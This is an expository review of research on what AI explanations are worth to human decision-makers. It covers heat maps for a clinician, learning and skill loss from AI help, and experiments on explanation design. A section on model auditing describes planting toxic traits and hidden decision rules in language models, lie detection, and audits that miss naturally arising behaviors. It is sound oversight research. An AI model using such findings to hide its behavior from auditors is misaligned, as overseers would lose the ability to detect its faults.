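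The comparison is weaker for what she learns. In the model, the doctor's weights always move toward the truth, but a doctor who learns from heat maps moves toward the AI's weights, which may be wrong. If the AI gave test 1 a weight of 0.5 instead of the true 0.3, and nothing else corrected her, she would end up with a loss of 0.04 per patient from that test. This is still better than the 0.09 from never using it, but if the AI's weight were above 0.6, she would be better off not learning from the heat maps.

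In this model, teaching reduces behavioral loss in later rounds and provides no information gain. An ideal agent would know the weights and predict perfectly from all three tests, starting with the first patient, so the entire 0.2525 is behavioral loss. In the example with the two shadows, even the ideal agent did not know which shadow mattered, so the heat map gave her an information gain. An analyst will find an information gain if the decision problem includes the doctor's ignorance, and a reduction in behavioral loss if the analyst treats that ignorance as a mistake.

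### Tests that are related to each other

Real test results are rarely independent. Guan, Raman and Fang (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features*, show that this changes the best policy. Suppose a doctor is learning to diagnose pneumonia with an AI that always recommends chest X-rays and blood cultures. She never sees an oxygen reading, so she never learns how much it matters. But she can roughly infer the reading from the other results, and she then gives the inferred value the wrong weight. If the tests were independent, she couldn't infer the missing reading from the others, so the problem wouldn't arise.

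In their simplest case, two tests are equally important, the doctor can run only one per patient, and she starts by giving both a weight of zero. The best policy always shows the same test if the correlation between the tests is below a threshold, and alternates if it is above. When each use removes about 5% of her remaining error, their formula gives a threshold of 0.31 for $\delta = 0.99$ and 0.74 for $\delta = 0.9$, so a patient algorithm should vary the tests even when they are only moderately correlated.

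With more tests, the best policy begins with a period of varied tests and then settles on a fixed set. In one simulated case, the varied period lasted 49 rounds at a correlation of 0.6 and more than 150 at 0.99. Guan and colleagues also prove that a fixed set can be worse than the best policy by any factor if the learning rule is unfavorable and $\delta$ is close enough to 1. The gap was smaller in their simulations. At a correlation of 0.5, the best policy's loss was 93% of the loss from the best fixed set. At 0.99 it was 53%, so using the fixed set nearly doubled the loss. These results come from proofs and simulations, without human participants.

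If the result carries over to explanations, a heat map's value depends on what the doctor has already seen. She would learn little from the hundredth heat map to highlight the same region, while one that highlighted a neglected region might help her read films where that region is obscured. A researcher who scored each heat map separately would miss this difference.

### When it is better to say nothing

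Help can also have a negative continuation value. In *When not to help*, Steyvers and Mayer (2025) model a person who becomes 30% less likely to follow the AI's next piece of advice each time it tells her something she would have got right anyway. The probability rises again when the advice saves her from a mistake, or when she makes a mistake without it.

Suppose she starts by following all advice and then gets three unnecessary tips on familiar tasks. The tips have no immediate benefit, because she is always right on those tasks. Afterwards she follows advice only 34% of the time. On an unfamiliar task, she is right 30% of the time alone and the AI is always right, so her chance of success has fallen from 100% to about 54%.

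In an illustrative simulation of 100 decisions, a policy that planned ahead and withheld advice on familiar tasks led to 91% correct decisions, compared with 85% for constant advice and 77% for none. The advantage disappeared when the person was right only 70% or 80% of the time on familiar tasks, because she then needed advice on all tasks. Steyvers and Mayer tested no human participants, and their model covers engagement, not skill. They also assumed that the AI never makes mistakes, which favors giving advice.

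Other work reaches a similar policy by different routes. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) lets the machine withhold advice, and derives algorithms that learn how likely the person is to follow advice and give it only at critical moments. In a large experiment reported in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022), people made better decisions when they received advice only where it was likely to help than when they received it constantly.

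Skill can also decline. The doctor in Noti and colleagues' model never forgets, but *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) assumes that skill grows with practice and decays when people delegate. People delegate more when AI-assisted work seems to go better than their own. In this model, AI help can improve performance at first but leave it worse in the long run than it would be without AI, and a more capable AI can make this outcome more likely. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) treats a worker's engagement with a task as an investment that lowers current output but raises future skill. A more reliable AI reduces both the need for human skill and the opportunities to practice it.

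The heat map in the first section led the clinician to side with the model more often. In the worst case, she would stop practicing and her own reading would fall from 70% to chance, while without the heat map she would have kept her skill. She would then be right 82% of the time when the model is available and 50% when it isn't, compared with 80% and 70% if she had never used the heat map. The heat map would lower her overall accuracy if the model were unavailable for more than about 9% of patients. Its measured behavioral value of 0.06 does not account for this loss of skill.

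*AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that withholding help indiscriminately is also a mistake, because it exposes learners to failures that are frustrating or teach them nothing. The paper sets up a game in which the learner tries to do the task well while an AI coach tries to improve her long-term ability to do it alone.

### What the analyst now has to specify

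To value learning, the analyst has to add five things to the decision problem: the person's initial beliefs, whether she will have the model later, the horizon, the discount rate and the learning rule.

The horizon is the number of decisions that count. In the three-test example, a study that stopped after two patients would favor tests 2 and 3, and a study with three patients would favor all three. A researcher can also fix the number of decisions instead of using a discount rate, as *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) does. In that paper, a decision-maker must learn from experience how her own confidence and the AI's relate to the outcome. Her regret is her total shortfall compared with someone who knew the best policy from the start. For any way of learning, there are cases where regret grows at least in proportion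 to the square root of the number of decisions. In such cases, four times as many decisions lead to at least about twice the regret, although the shortfall per decision can halve. An explanation that sped up learning would lower her regret, though the paper does not test explanations.

The discount rate is partly a moral choice when the decisions concern different people. In the three-test example, the first patient is put at a disadvantage so that the doctor can learn, and later patients benefit. Noti and colleagues say that in an emergency it may be best to work with what the doctor already knows and leave teaching for cases with less time pressure. Their patience parameter makes the choice explicit, but someone still has to set its value.

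The learning rule is the hardest to justify, because the analyst has to predict how a person's beliefs will change. How much an error matters depends on the case. In the model of Noti and colleagues, misjudging the speed of learning distorts a test's estimated value in proportion to the square of the doctor's initial mistake about that test, so it distorts the value of test 1 a hundred times as much as the value of test 3. In a simulated two-test case, Guan and colleagues found that getting the speed of learning wrong by 50% lowered performance by only 1.5%, while an equally large error about how people infer missing results lowered it by 19%. These figures hold only if the general form of the learning rule is right. Someone who learns nothing from a heat map, or forgets what they learned within a week, would not fit either model.

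Researchers have proposed two ways to avoid guessing how people learn. Guan and colleagues suggest fitting the learning rule to records of how people have learned. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026), which concerns shared control of tasks such as performance driving, estimates how much a person could learn from a situation, and does so without explicitly modelling how assistance changes learning.

Without this kind of evidence, continuation value is as easy to abuse as an invented payoff, because a large $\delta$ and a fast learning rule can make almost any explanation look worthwhile. But researchers can check a learning rule's predictions by taking the explanation away and scoring people on new cases.

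## Do people learn from AI explanations?

Several research groups have run this kind of test after giving people AI explanations, and others after giving people a chatbot that will explain things on request but will also do the work for them. Some chatbot studies are much larger and longer, but they can't isolate the effect of explanations.

### Explanations with and without a recommendation

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat or fiber. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat, and each fact came up in three questions. The first measured what people already knew. The second came with some kind of help, and the third tested them again without it.

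In each experiment, every participant got three forms of help, each on different facts. For some facts, they answered and then learned only whether they were right. For others, they also read a sentence stating the fact. For the rest, they had a simulated AI, whose design varied between experiments. The AI was always right, although participants were told it was right "most of the time".

The learning scores below compare the third question with the first. A score of 0.30 means roughly that people closed 30% of the gap between their first result and a perfect one.

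| Experiment | What the AI showed | People | Learning: AI | Learning: right/wrong feedback | Learning: feedback plus the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 2 | Both, after the person's own answer | 268 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| 3 | Explanation only | 221 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three AI designs improved people's answers while they had the help, but only the explanation without a recommendation taught them more than right/wrong feedback did (p = 0.0007). A replication with new participants gave the same result. Gajos and Mamykina hypothesize that people who see a recommendation can act on it without thinking about the explanation, while people who see only the explanation have to work out which meal it points to.

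The researchers had expected the second design to work as well, because people had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. It didn't, even though people learned from the same sentence when it came as feedback on their answers. The researchers suggest that people may attend more to information from human experts, or to a direct verdict on their answer, than to optional advice from an AI.

The evidence against recommendations comes from comparing separate experiments, since no participant saw both an explanation alone and an explanation with a recommendation. Most people in the first experiment were unpaid volunteers and most in the third were paid workers, but the replication used only volunteers, so recruitment probably doesn't account for the difference. The screen design might account for it, because green arrows pointed at the explanation in the third experiment and at the recommended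 answer in the other two.

These explanations also differ from the heat map in the clinician's case, because nobody can compute from a picture of two meals that avocados are fatty. An ideal agent who started out ignorant about food would therefore have gained from the explanation by the third question. People who read it next to a recommendation had the same information but gained little from it, so their shortfall is a behavioral loss.

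### Explanations aimed at a likely mistake

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, showed participants an AI's recommendation and varied the explanation. Participants chose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person, such as a retired woman of 62 who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommended pilates for her, and an ordinary explanation listed the reasons. In a contrastive explanation, participants read that many people would choose resistance training, and then why pilates does more for flexibility. The researchers predicted the popular wrong answer with a model trained on choices that other laypeople had made without help.

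The analysis covers 628 people, each randomly assigned to one of five conditions. Participants did five tasks alone, then 14 with whatever help their condition offered, then five new ones alone. The AI was right on 10 of the 14 assisted tasks. Two conditions used variants of the contrastive explanation. One compared the AI's choice with a random alternative, and the other had participants answer first and compared the AI's choice with their answer.

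The table gives accuracy on the last five tasks, adjusted for the first five. Cohen's d is the difference in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Accuracy | d | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted mistake vs no AI | 0.47 vs 0.32 | 0.65 | Yes |
| Own answer vs no AI | 0.43 vs 0.32 | 0.47 | Yes |
| Random alternative vs no AI | 0.41 vs 0.32 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Ordinary explanation vs no AI | 0.39 vs 0.32 | 0.30 | No |
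| Predicted mistake vs ordinary explanation | 0.47 vs 0.39 | 0.35 | Yes |
| Own answer vs ordinary explanation | 0.43 vs 0.39 | 0.16 | No |
| Predicted mistake vs random alternative | 0.47 vs 0.41 | 0.26 | No (p = 0.09) |
| Predicted mistake vs own answer | 0.47 vs 0.43 | 0.18 | No |

Only the version that predicted the mistake was clearly better than an ordinary explanation. The version that responded to the participant's own answer was better than no AI, but not better than the ordinary explanation. The prediction itself may not have mattered, because a random alternative did nearly as well.

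Ordinary explanations may well teach something even though their effect was reported as not significant, since its 95% interval ran from 0.03 to 0.57. However, the researchers dropped people who scored below 20% only from the conditions with AI. The group without AI may therefore have kept more people who were guessing, which would make every AI condition look better by comparison. The comparisons between kinds of explanation don't have this problem.

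Neither paper includes a group that saw a recommendation with no explanation. They can show that one explanation teaches more than another, or more than no help, but not how adding an explanation to a recommendation affects learning.

### Why a score for each decision misses the difference

During the 14 assisted tasks, accuracy was 0.56 with the predicted-mistake explanation and 0.58 with the ordinary one, a difference well within chance. Both groups saw the same recommendations and mostly made the same choices, but they differed in what they knew afterwards. A study that measured only behavioral value, the improvement while people have the explanation, would not have detected this difference in knowledge.

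If we take all the figures at face value and each person then makes some decisions alone, the ordinary explanation starts 0.28 correct answers ahead (14 tasks at 0.02 each). The other explanation gains 0.08 on each later decision, so it catches up by the fourth.

In the first nutrition experiment, people who got the AI's recommendation and explanation scored 0.34 on the question they were answering. People who read the fact after answering scored 0.16, no better than people who got right/wrong feedback (0.17), because the fact came too late to help on that question. By the third question, though, people had learned more from the fact than from the AI.

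### What AI help does to learning

The largest losses of skill appear in studies of assistants that can do the whole task. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a randomized trial at the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to write two short programs with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had an assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

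The group with AI scored 50% and the group without it 67%, according to Anthropic's own summary (d = 0.74, p = 0.01). The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not significant. Everyone in the AI group completed the second program, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time, so the assistant looks mildly helpful if judged only on the programs.

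Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked. Twelve people relied on the assistant to write or fix their code, and they averaged about 33% on the quiz. Another twelve asked conceptual questions or asked for explanations of the code, and they averaged about 69%. People were not randomly assigned to these groups, so better programmers may have asked better questions. The groups also combine six patterns of use, each with two to seven people. Even if the difference is causal, those who sought explanations did about as well as people without AI, so the explanations would have prevented a loss in learning without adding much.

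*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports similar effects after 10 to 15 minutes of help. Across three experiments with 1,222 people, some participants used a chatbot and then lost access to it without warning. In the first experiment, people who had used the chatbot solved 57% of the final fraction problems, compared with 74% for those who never had it. The chatbot users also skipped more problems.

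Part of that gap came from a flaw that Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, which removed many weak participants from the group without AI but few from the group that could ask the AI for answers. When they instead screened people with a test taken before the AI was available, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. It was still significant (p = 0.019), but the difference in skipping no longer was.

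In that second experiment, people who said they used the AI for hints solved 76% of the final problems, and people who said they used it for answers solved 65%. People who had the AI but said they didn't use it solved 89%, compared with 77% in the group that never had it. Neither of these last two groups had any help, so the difference between them must come from who chose not to use the AI. The people who asked for hints may have been unusual too, so we should be cautious about comparing them with the people who asked for answers.

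*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) summarizes better evidence on hints, from a high school mathematics trial in which Bastani and colleagues randomized the design of the assistant. A standard ChatGPT interface raised grades on practice problems by 48% but lowered grades on exams taken without AI by 17%. A tutor that gave hints also raised practice grades, without the loss on the exam.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) varied the price of help with logic puzzles for 75 people. Skill improved less with cheap help than with no help, but the evidence is weak (one-sided p < 0.10).

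Education researchers found much the same before chatbots. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reviews research showing that students who ask someone to finish a problem for them learn less than students who ask for just enough help to continue. It also cites a meta-analysis of 64 studies in which prompting learners to explain things themselves produced moderate gains. Learners' own explanations sometimes worked better than ones written for them. This fits the nutrition result, since people who saw only a fact had to work out the rest of the argument themselves.

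### Experts and chess computers

Most of these participants were novices, and they could usually have learned what the AI knew from a textbook. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) tried to teach experts something no human had taught them. The researchers looked inside AlphaZero, a system that learned chess by playing against itself, for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from example positions and it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.

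Four top grandmasters then tried some positions, studied examples of a concept with AlphaZero's play, and did better on new positions. A before-and-after comparison of four players can't show how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice. The test on weaker networks had a better control. It compared examples of a concept with random AlphaZero positions, and the networks learned more from the concept examples.

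An ideal agent could calculate the best move in any chess position, so these concepts contain no information by the benchmark's measure. The grandmasters' gains were therefore reductions in behavioral loss, and they appeared on positions where the grandmasters had no help.

Learning also depends on which feedback people seek. Riedl and Bogert's *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity* used records of 52,000 online chess players. AI feedback on failures improved their later play and feedback on successes made it worse, but players were far more likely to ask for feedback after a success.

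### Weeks, months and years

The experiments on explanations by Gajos and Mamykina and by Buçinca and colleagues tested people in a single session. No published experiment seems to measure what people retain from AI explanations, as distinct from AI help in general, after weeks or months.

The closest evidence comes from a 12-week chess course for 216 chess club members, which Glessmer (2026) describes in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*. According to the project's *Research platform overview*, a program alerted all players when a position contained an optimal move. One group could also ask it to reveal the move. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, reports that this group improved by 30%, compared with 64% for the players who got only the alerts. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the players who asked for moves knew they relied on this help too much but still asked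 more often over time. An alert is hardly an explanation, but like the nutrition facts, it directs attention and leaves the decision to the person.

Other long studies concern AI help of every kind, and their results differ:

- In a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, which Yao describes, only senior lawyers did better than the control group on a later task without AI. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, but more of them did either well or badly.
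- Call-center workers who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during outages than they had before it arrived, also according to Yao.
- Students who studied with ChatGPT remembered less weeks later, in an experiment that Dolan (2026) reports in *ChatGPT acts as a “cognitive crutch” that weakens memory, new research suggests*.
- In a study of 26,000 students reported by The Decoder, homework scores rose by 18% six months after students first used AI, while scores on closed-book exams fell by 20%. The full effect on entrance exams took about two years to appear.
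- After hospitals introduced AI for colonoscopies, doctors' detection rate for adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% in procedures without AI.

The student and colonoscopy studies did not randomize who used AI. The Decoder's figures depend on the assumption that students who took up AI would otherwise have developed like those who hadn't yet taken it up. Colonoscopy is the closest real example of the clinician who stops practicing, but other things may have changed in those hospitals over the same period.

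Yao's own study suggests why the results vary. He followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site and looked for practice records that resembled AI use, such as more problems solved at the first attempt. Among ordinary users, those whose records more strongly resembled AI use improved slightly more slowly. Among users who had qualified for contests that prohibit AI, there was no significant link. One interpretation is that people who qualify for these contests tend to use AI to help them practice rather than to do the work for them. But Yao inferred AI use from the records, and people who are getting better would also solve more problems at the first attempt.

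### What a study has to measure

To tell whether an explanation teaches people, a study needs to measure what they can do beforehand, then test them without help on cases they haven't seen. Buçinca and colleagues did this in a short online session. Asking people whether they feel more competent can't replace the test, because in that study the feeling did not correlate with what they had learned.

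Keeping AI out of the test takes some work. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and explicit warnings only lowered this to about 25%. Shen and Tamkin had to change platforms and check screen recordings. The test also has to separate skill from effort, since someone who skips a fraction problem may know how to solve it. Liu and colleagues therefore reported skipped problems separately.

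Testing people after a delay matters because it shows how many later decisions the learning improves. If the predicted-mistake explanation keeps its advantage of 0.08 per solo decision, it makes up its initial deficit of 0.28 and overtakes the ordinary explanation after four decisions. If the advantage halves with every decision, it adds up to at most 0.16, and the explanation never catches up. An immediate test can't distinguish these possibilities.

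New test cases also vary in how much they differ from the ones people learned from. The nutrition test used a different question about the same fact, and the exercise test used new people but the same seven exercises. A doctor who has learned from a heat map might have to read a film from another hospital's scanner. She might also have learned the model's errors along with what it gets right, so the test needs cases where the model is wrong. The nutrition experiments couldn't include any, because their AI was always right.

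## When does an explanation tell you about the model itself?

A clinician might also look at a heat map to decide whether to rely on the model at all. The ideal agent of the first section never needs to do this, but real users often do, especially when their hospital has adopted a model that somebody else tested on other patients.

### The clinician changes hospitals

Suppose the clinician moves to a new hospital. Half of the patients there have the disease, and her own reading is still right 70% of the time. The hospital uses one of two models, and she thinks each is equally likely. The sound model bases its predictions on the lungs and is right 90% of the time everywhere. The other relies on a shortcut, a faint texture at the edge of the film that she can't see.

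At her old hospital that texture came from a portable scanner, which staff used mostly for the sickest patients, so the shortcut was right 90% of the time. At the new hospital the texture appears at random, and the shortcut is right only 50% of the time. The model's errors are still independent of hers.

Both models score 90% on test data from the old hospital, so their scores can't show which one is sound. A heat map can help tell them apart, because it marks the lungs if the model is sound and the edge of the film if it isn't.

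| | Old hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the sound model | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy of the shortcut model | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Her best accuracy without the heat map | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Her best accuracy with the heat map | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Information gain | 0 | 0.10 |

Without the heat map, the model's predictions at the new hospital are right 70% of the time on average, the same as hers. When the two disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so she can't do better than 70%. With the heat map, she is right 90% of the time when the model is sound and she follows it, and 70% of the time when it is a shortcut model and she ignores it, which averages 80%.

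At the old hospital she should follow the model in either case, so the heat map doesn't help her treat patients there. It would still help a manager there decide whether to pass the model on to the new hospital.

### The step of the proof that fails

Half of the garbling proof still holds, since the clinician can always ignore the heat map. The other half fails because she could not have produced the heat map herself from the film and the prediction, as in the example with the two shadows.

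*Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) gives the exact requirement, which is that a single garbling function has to reproduce the signal in every state. Here this means that, for every state $s$,

$$p(z\mid x,\hat y,s)=p(z\mid x,\hat y)$$

Given the film $x$ and the prediction $\hat y$, the probability of a particular heat map $z$ must not depend on the state. Guo and colleagues meet this condition by defining an explanation as a function of the features and the prediction. But the heat map also depends on the model, and the clinician doesn't know which model she has.

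A fact about the model can be evidence about a patient. Suppose she reads a film as healthy and the model labels it as diseased. If the patient is ill, the model was right, which makes it more likely to be the sound one. The chance that the heat map marks the lungs is then 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or 64%. If the patient is healthy, the model was wrong, and the chance is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or 17%. So a mark on the lungs is evidence of disease. At the old hospital both chances are 50%, so the heat map is not evidence either way.

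Alone, this heat map gives no information about the patient, so its independent value from the first section, $R_Z-R_\varnothing$, is zero. A researcher who ranked explanation methods by that number would put it last. Amin and colleagues call signals complements when their combined value exceeds the sum of their separate values, and prove that the value a signal adds to what a person already knows can exceed its independent value by any factor. The heat map is an extreme case because its independent value is zero.

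Guo and colleagues treat the benchmark with the features, $R_X$, as an upper limit for anyone who sees the features, the prediction and the explanation. This limit also fails at the new hospital, where the benchmark is 0.70 and a clinician with the heat map reaches 0.80.

### Why new payoffs are not enough

Changing the payoffs would not remove the zero gain in the first section, because Blackwell's theorem covers every decision problem. Guo and colleagues note that when the state is yes-or-no, it is enough to check payoffs with a single switching point, the probability of disease at which the agent changes her choice. If an explanation is a garbling of the film and the prediction, the gain would be zero at every switching point.

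Suppose the hospital offers the clinician a bonus for reporting a broken model. If she already knows which model the hospital has, she can earn the bonus without the heat map. A new payoff helped in the physics case only because the student had not seen the data behind the counselor's advice.

The analyst therefore has to change what the agent knows. The payoffs then determine how much the new knowledge is worth. If a missed illness is five times as bad as a needless treatment, the heat map lowers the expected loss per patient from 0.48 to 0.38 at the new hospital but still has no effect at the old one.

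### Outcomes compete with explanations

The clinician could also learn about the model from its results, if she finds out one patient's true condition before she sees the next. The model is right about the first patient with probability 0.70. If it was right, she now thinks there is a 64% chance that it is sound, and following it on the next patient makes her right 75.7% of the time. If it was wrong, she relies on her own reading and is right 70% of the time. Her expected accuracy on the next patient is 0.70 × 0.757 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.74, so the heat map would add 0.06 instead of 0.10.

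She can learn a little about the model even without any outcomes. Her readings agree with a sound model on 66% of patients and with a shortcut model on 50%, so frequent agreement suggests that the model is sound.

| What she has seen before the next patient | Best accuracy | What the heat map would add |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Ten predictions and her own readings, no outcomes | 0.74 | 0.06 |
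| One outcome | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| Three outcomes | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| Ten outcomes | 0.79 | 0.01 |

Ten predictions without outcomes are about as informative as one outcome. This holds only if the user knows her own accuracy and her errors are independent of the model's.

The heat map is therefore most useful where people learn the outcomes late or never. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and a doctor who decides against a biopsy may not learn for years what it would have found. If the hospital has records with known outcomes, it could test the model on ten of its own past patients and get nearly all of the heat map's benefit without any explanation.

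Experiments with people support the point about feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants saw how confident an AI was, judged whether its answer was right and got immediate feedback. They learned to correct for an AI that was overconfident or underconfident, and even for one whose accuracy fell as its stated confidence rose. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants got advice from an opaque algorithm on whether somebody was over 21, but no feedback. As a group, they showed no learning over time. The two tasks also differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) points out that people who act on financial, dietary or career advice may wait a long time to find out whether it was good.

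### An audit of a model trained on toxic text

In one demonstration by Guo and colleagues, the auditor does not know which model produced a text. They trained one language model on toxic comments from a public dataset and another on non-toxic ones. For each test text, they picked one of the two models at random to write a continuation. The auditor judges whether the continuation came from the model trained on toxic comments, and scores 1 if correct and 0 if wrong.

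The auditor sees the text, the continuation and descriptions of one to five internal features. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into separate patterns, 8,192 in this case. The language model Qwen3-14B wrote a short description of each feature after reading texts in which that feature was active.

The value of the features to the ideal agent rose as more were added, up to three, and then leveled off. With three or more, the features alone gave the agent about 96% of the available value.

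No people took part in the audit. Qwen3-14B also played the auditor, and its accuracy changed as follows, compared with seeing only the text and the continuation:

| Features shown | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that the simulated auditor left much of the available information unused. It is hard to say what human auditors would do, because the same language model wrote and read the descriptions, which may have made them easier for it to use than for a person. The auditor's instructions also differed slightly between the two conditions. Only the version with features told it to act as a security analyst, but a single feature had no effect, which suggests that this wording mattered little.

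The garbling proof does not apply to this audit. The two models process the same text differently, so their active features can differ even when they write the same continuation. Guo and colleagues count internal features as explanations if the input and the prediction determine them. That condition holds within any one model, but here the auditor does not know which model she has. Hullman uses the same audit as an example in her post on interpretability, then describes typical explanations as garblings because they are functions of the model. When the model is the unknown, an explanation is informative because it is a function of the model.

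The audit also shows how the ceiling $R_X$ can mislead. Since Guo and colleagues assigned the models at random, the test texts contain no evidence about which model continued them. An agent who saw only the texts would be guessing, so the texts' theoretic value would be zero. The reported value is above zero, probably because the estimation procedure clusters texts within groups of similar explanations and predictions, so a text's cluster also contains information about its explanation.

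Each verdict in the audit is based on a single text, but a real auditor would study one model on many texts. If she were right on 54% of single texts and her errors were independent, a majority vote over her verdicts on 100 texts would be right almost 80% of the time. Small gains in accuracy on single texts could therefore matter more than they appear to.

Other work suggests that examining a model's internals often adds little to observing its behavior. *Pando* (2026) trained language models to follow hidden decision rules and gave an auditing agent ten examples of each model's answers. When the models gave faithful explanations, questioning them worked at least as well as every method that examined their internals. Those methods helped only when they isolated the features the decision depended on.

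*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) found that, in tests of lie detection, access to a model's hidden layers did not seem to help on cases unlike those the detector had learned from. Another limitation is that researchers deliberately gave the toxic-text models the trait the auditor was looking for. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that a tool that finds such planted behaviors may not find ones that arise on their own.

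### The odds and the knowledge she brings

The gain of 0.10 at the new hospital depends on the even odds between the two models. If she thinks the model is sound with probability $p$, the information gain is

$$0.2\times\min(p,\,1-p)$$

The heat map is worth most at even odds. The gain falls to 0.04 if she thinks that four models in five are sound, and to 0.01 if she thinks that 19 in 20 are. If she is certain that the model is sound, the heat map is worth nothing by her own odds, even when the model is broken. She would keep following the broken model and be right half the time. An analyst who reports a value for an explanation therefore has to say where the odds came from. The best source would be a record of how often models in use turn out to rely on shortcuts.

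The clinician also has to know what a mark on the edge of the film means. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, distinguish between understanding what the model does, understanding the task and recognizing the model's errors. They argue formally that an explanation alone can improve understanding of the model, but can improve the other two only if people bring relevant intuitions about the task. The heat map shows that the model uses the edge, but the clinician has to know that lung disease doesn't show up there. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) describes two kinds of useful intuition, one about which features are relevant and the other about how they affect the outcome.

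In Chen and colleagues' experiments, participants agreed with the AI more often when the researchers removed the cues that participants' intuitions relied on, and when the explanation matched their intuitions. This shows that intuition affects how people use explanations, but agreeing more doesn't necessarily mean catching more errors. The researchers say their experiments don't directly test their theorems.

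What an explanation should point out also depends on who receives it. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) models a speaker who tries to be useful to a listener. The speaker cites causes the listener didn't already know about, and the best cause to cite can change with the decision the listener faces. For example, a second heat map that marks the edge is of little use to a clinician who has already heard about the scanner texture.

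### When almost any model is possible

The clinician's problem is unusually easy because she has only two models to choose between. In *Explaining Models*, Yang, Yoder and Zentefis (2025) allow the true model to be almost any function from inputs to outputs. The decision-maker can't understand that model, so someone gives her a simpler one, such as a straight line. According to the paper, the explanation methods LIME and SHAP work roughly this way. The decision-maker has no probabilities for the possible models, and she judges each action by how it would turn out under the worst model that fits the explanation.

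If she cares only about her average payoff, and inputs and outputs affect that payoff separately, a best-fitting line serves her as well as a perfect understanding of the model. Any two models with the same best-fitting line have the same average output, so it doesn't matter to her which of them is true.

It is also fragile, because the line has to be fitted to exactly the distribution of cases that she will face. Yang and colleagues prove that there are distributions arbitrarily close to the right one that make the explanation useless to her. If she cares about the worst case instead of the average, no explanation of this kind helps. A simple model has a fixed number of coefficients, which leave the true model's output undetermined at nearly every input. Similarly, a diagnostic model can be right 90% of the time and still fail on every patient from one ward.

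These results depend on ruling out almost no models. Yang and colleagues say that theory can restore the value of explanations by excluding some models, for instance if a treatment's effect can only rise with age. The clinician's assumption that there are just two possible models also does this, but it excludes far more than anyone could justify in a real hospital. If the true fault is one nobody has thought of, it won't be among the models she considers.

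Another suggestion is to skip the explanation and recommend the best action. This works only if whoever makes the recommendation knows both the true model and the user's payoffs. At the new hospital, someone would first have to find out which model it has.

### Taking the explanation on trust

The clinician gains from the heat map because she can't compute it herself, but for the same reason she can't easily check it.

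The benefit can be large when the explanation is truthful. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies an auditor who can query a hidden model and wants to know whether it uses a particular feature, such as postcode in loan decisions. Without explanations, she can test random pairs of applicants who differ only in postcode, but she needs about 300 pairs to have a 95% chance of catching a model whose decision changes in 1% of such pairs.

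For someone who knows that the model is linear, meaning that it adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, one counterfactual explanation is enough to show which features the model uses. The nearest applicant who would get a different decision differs from the original in each feature in proportion to its weight. Suppose the bank refuses someone with an income of 30 and a postcode score of 2, and the nearest accepted applicant has 33 and 3. The postcode score changed, so the model uses it. Other explanations help less. An anchor, which describes a region where the prediction stays the same, may in the worst case add no information beyond the predictions, although it reduced the number of queries in typical cases.

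For these results, Yadav and colleagues assume that the company answers truthfully. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) drops this assumption and considers auditors who pool many predictions and explanations and check whether they are consistent with each other. When a model has many input features, auditors can need an enormous number of queries, so users may have no practical way to tell whether a company made up its explanations.

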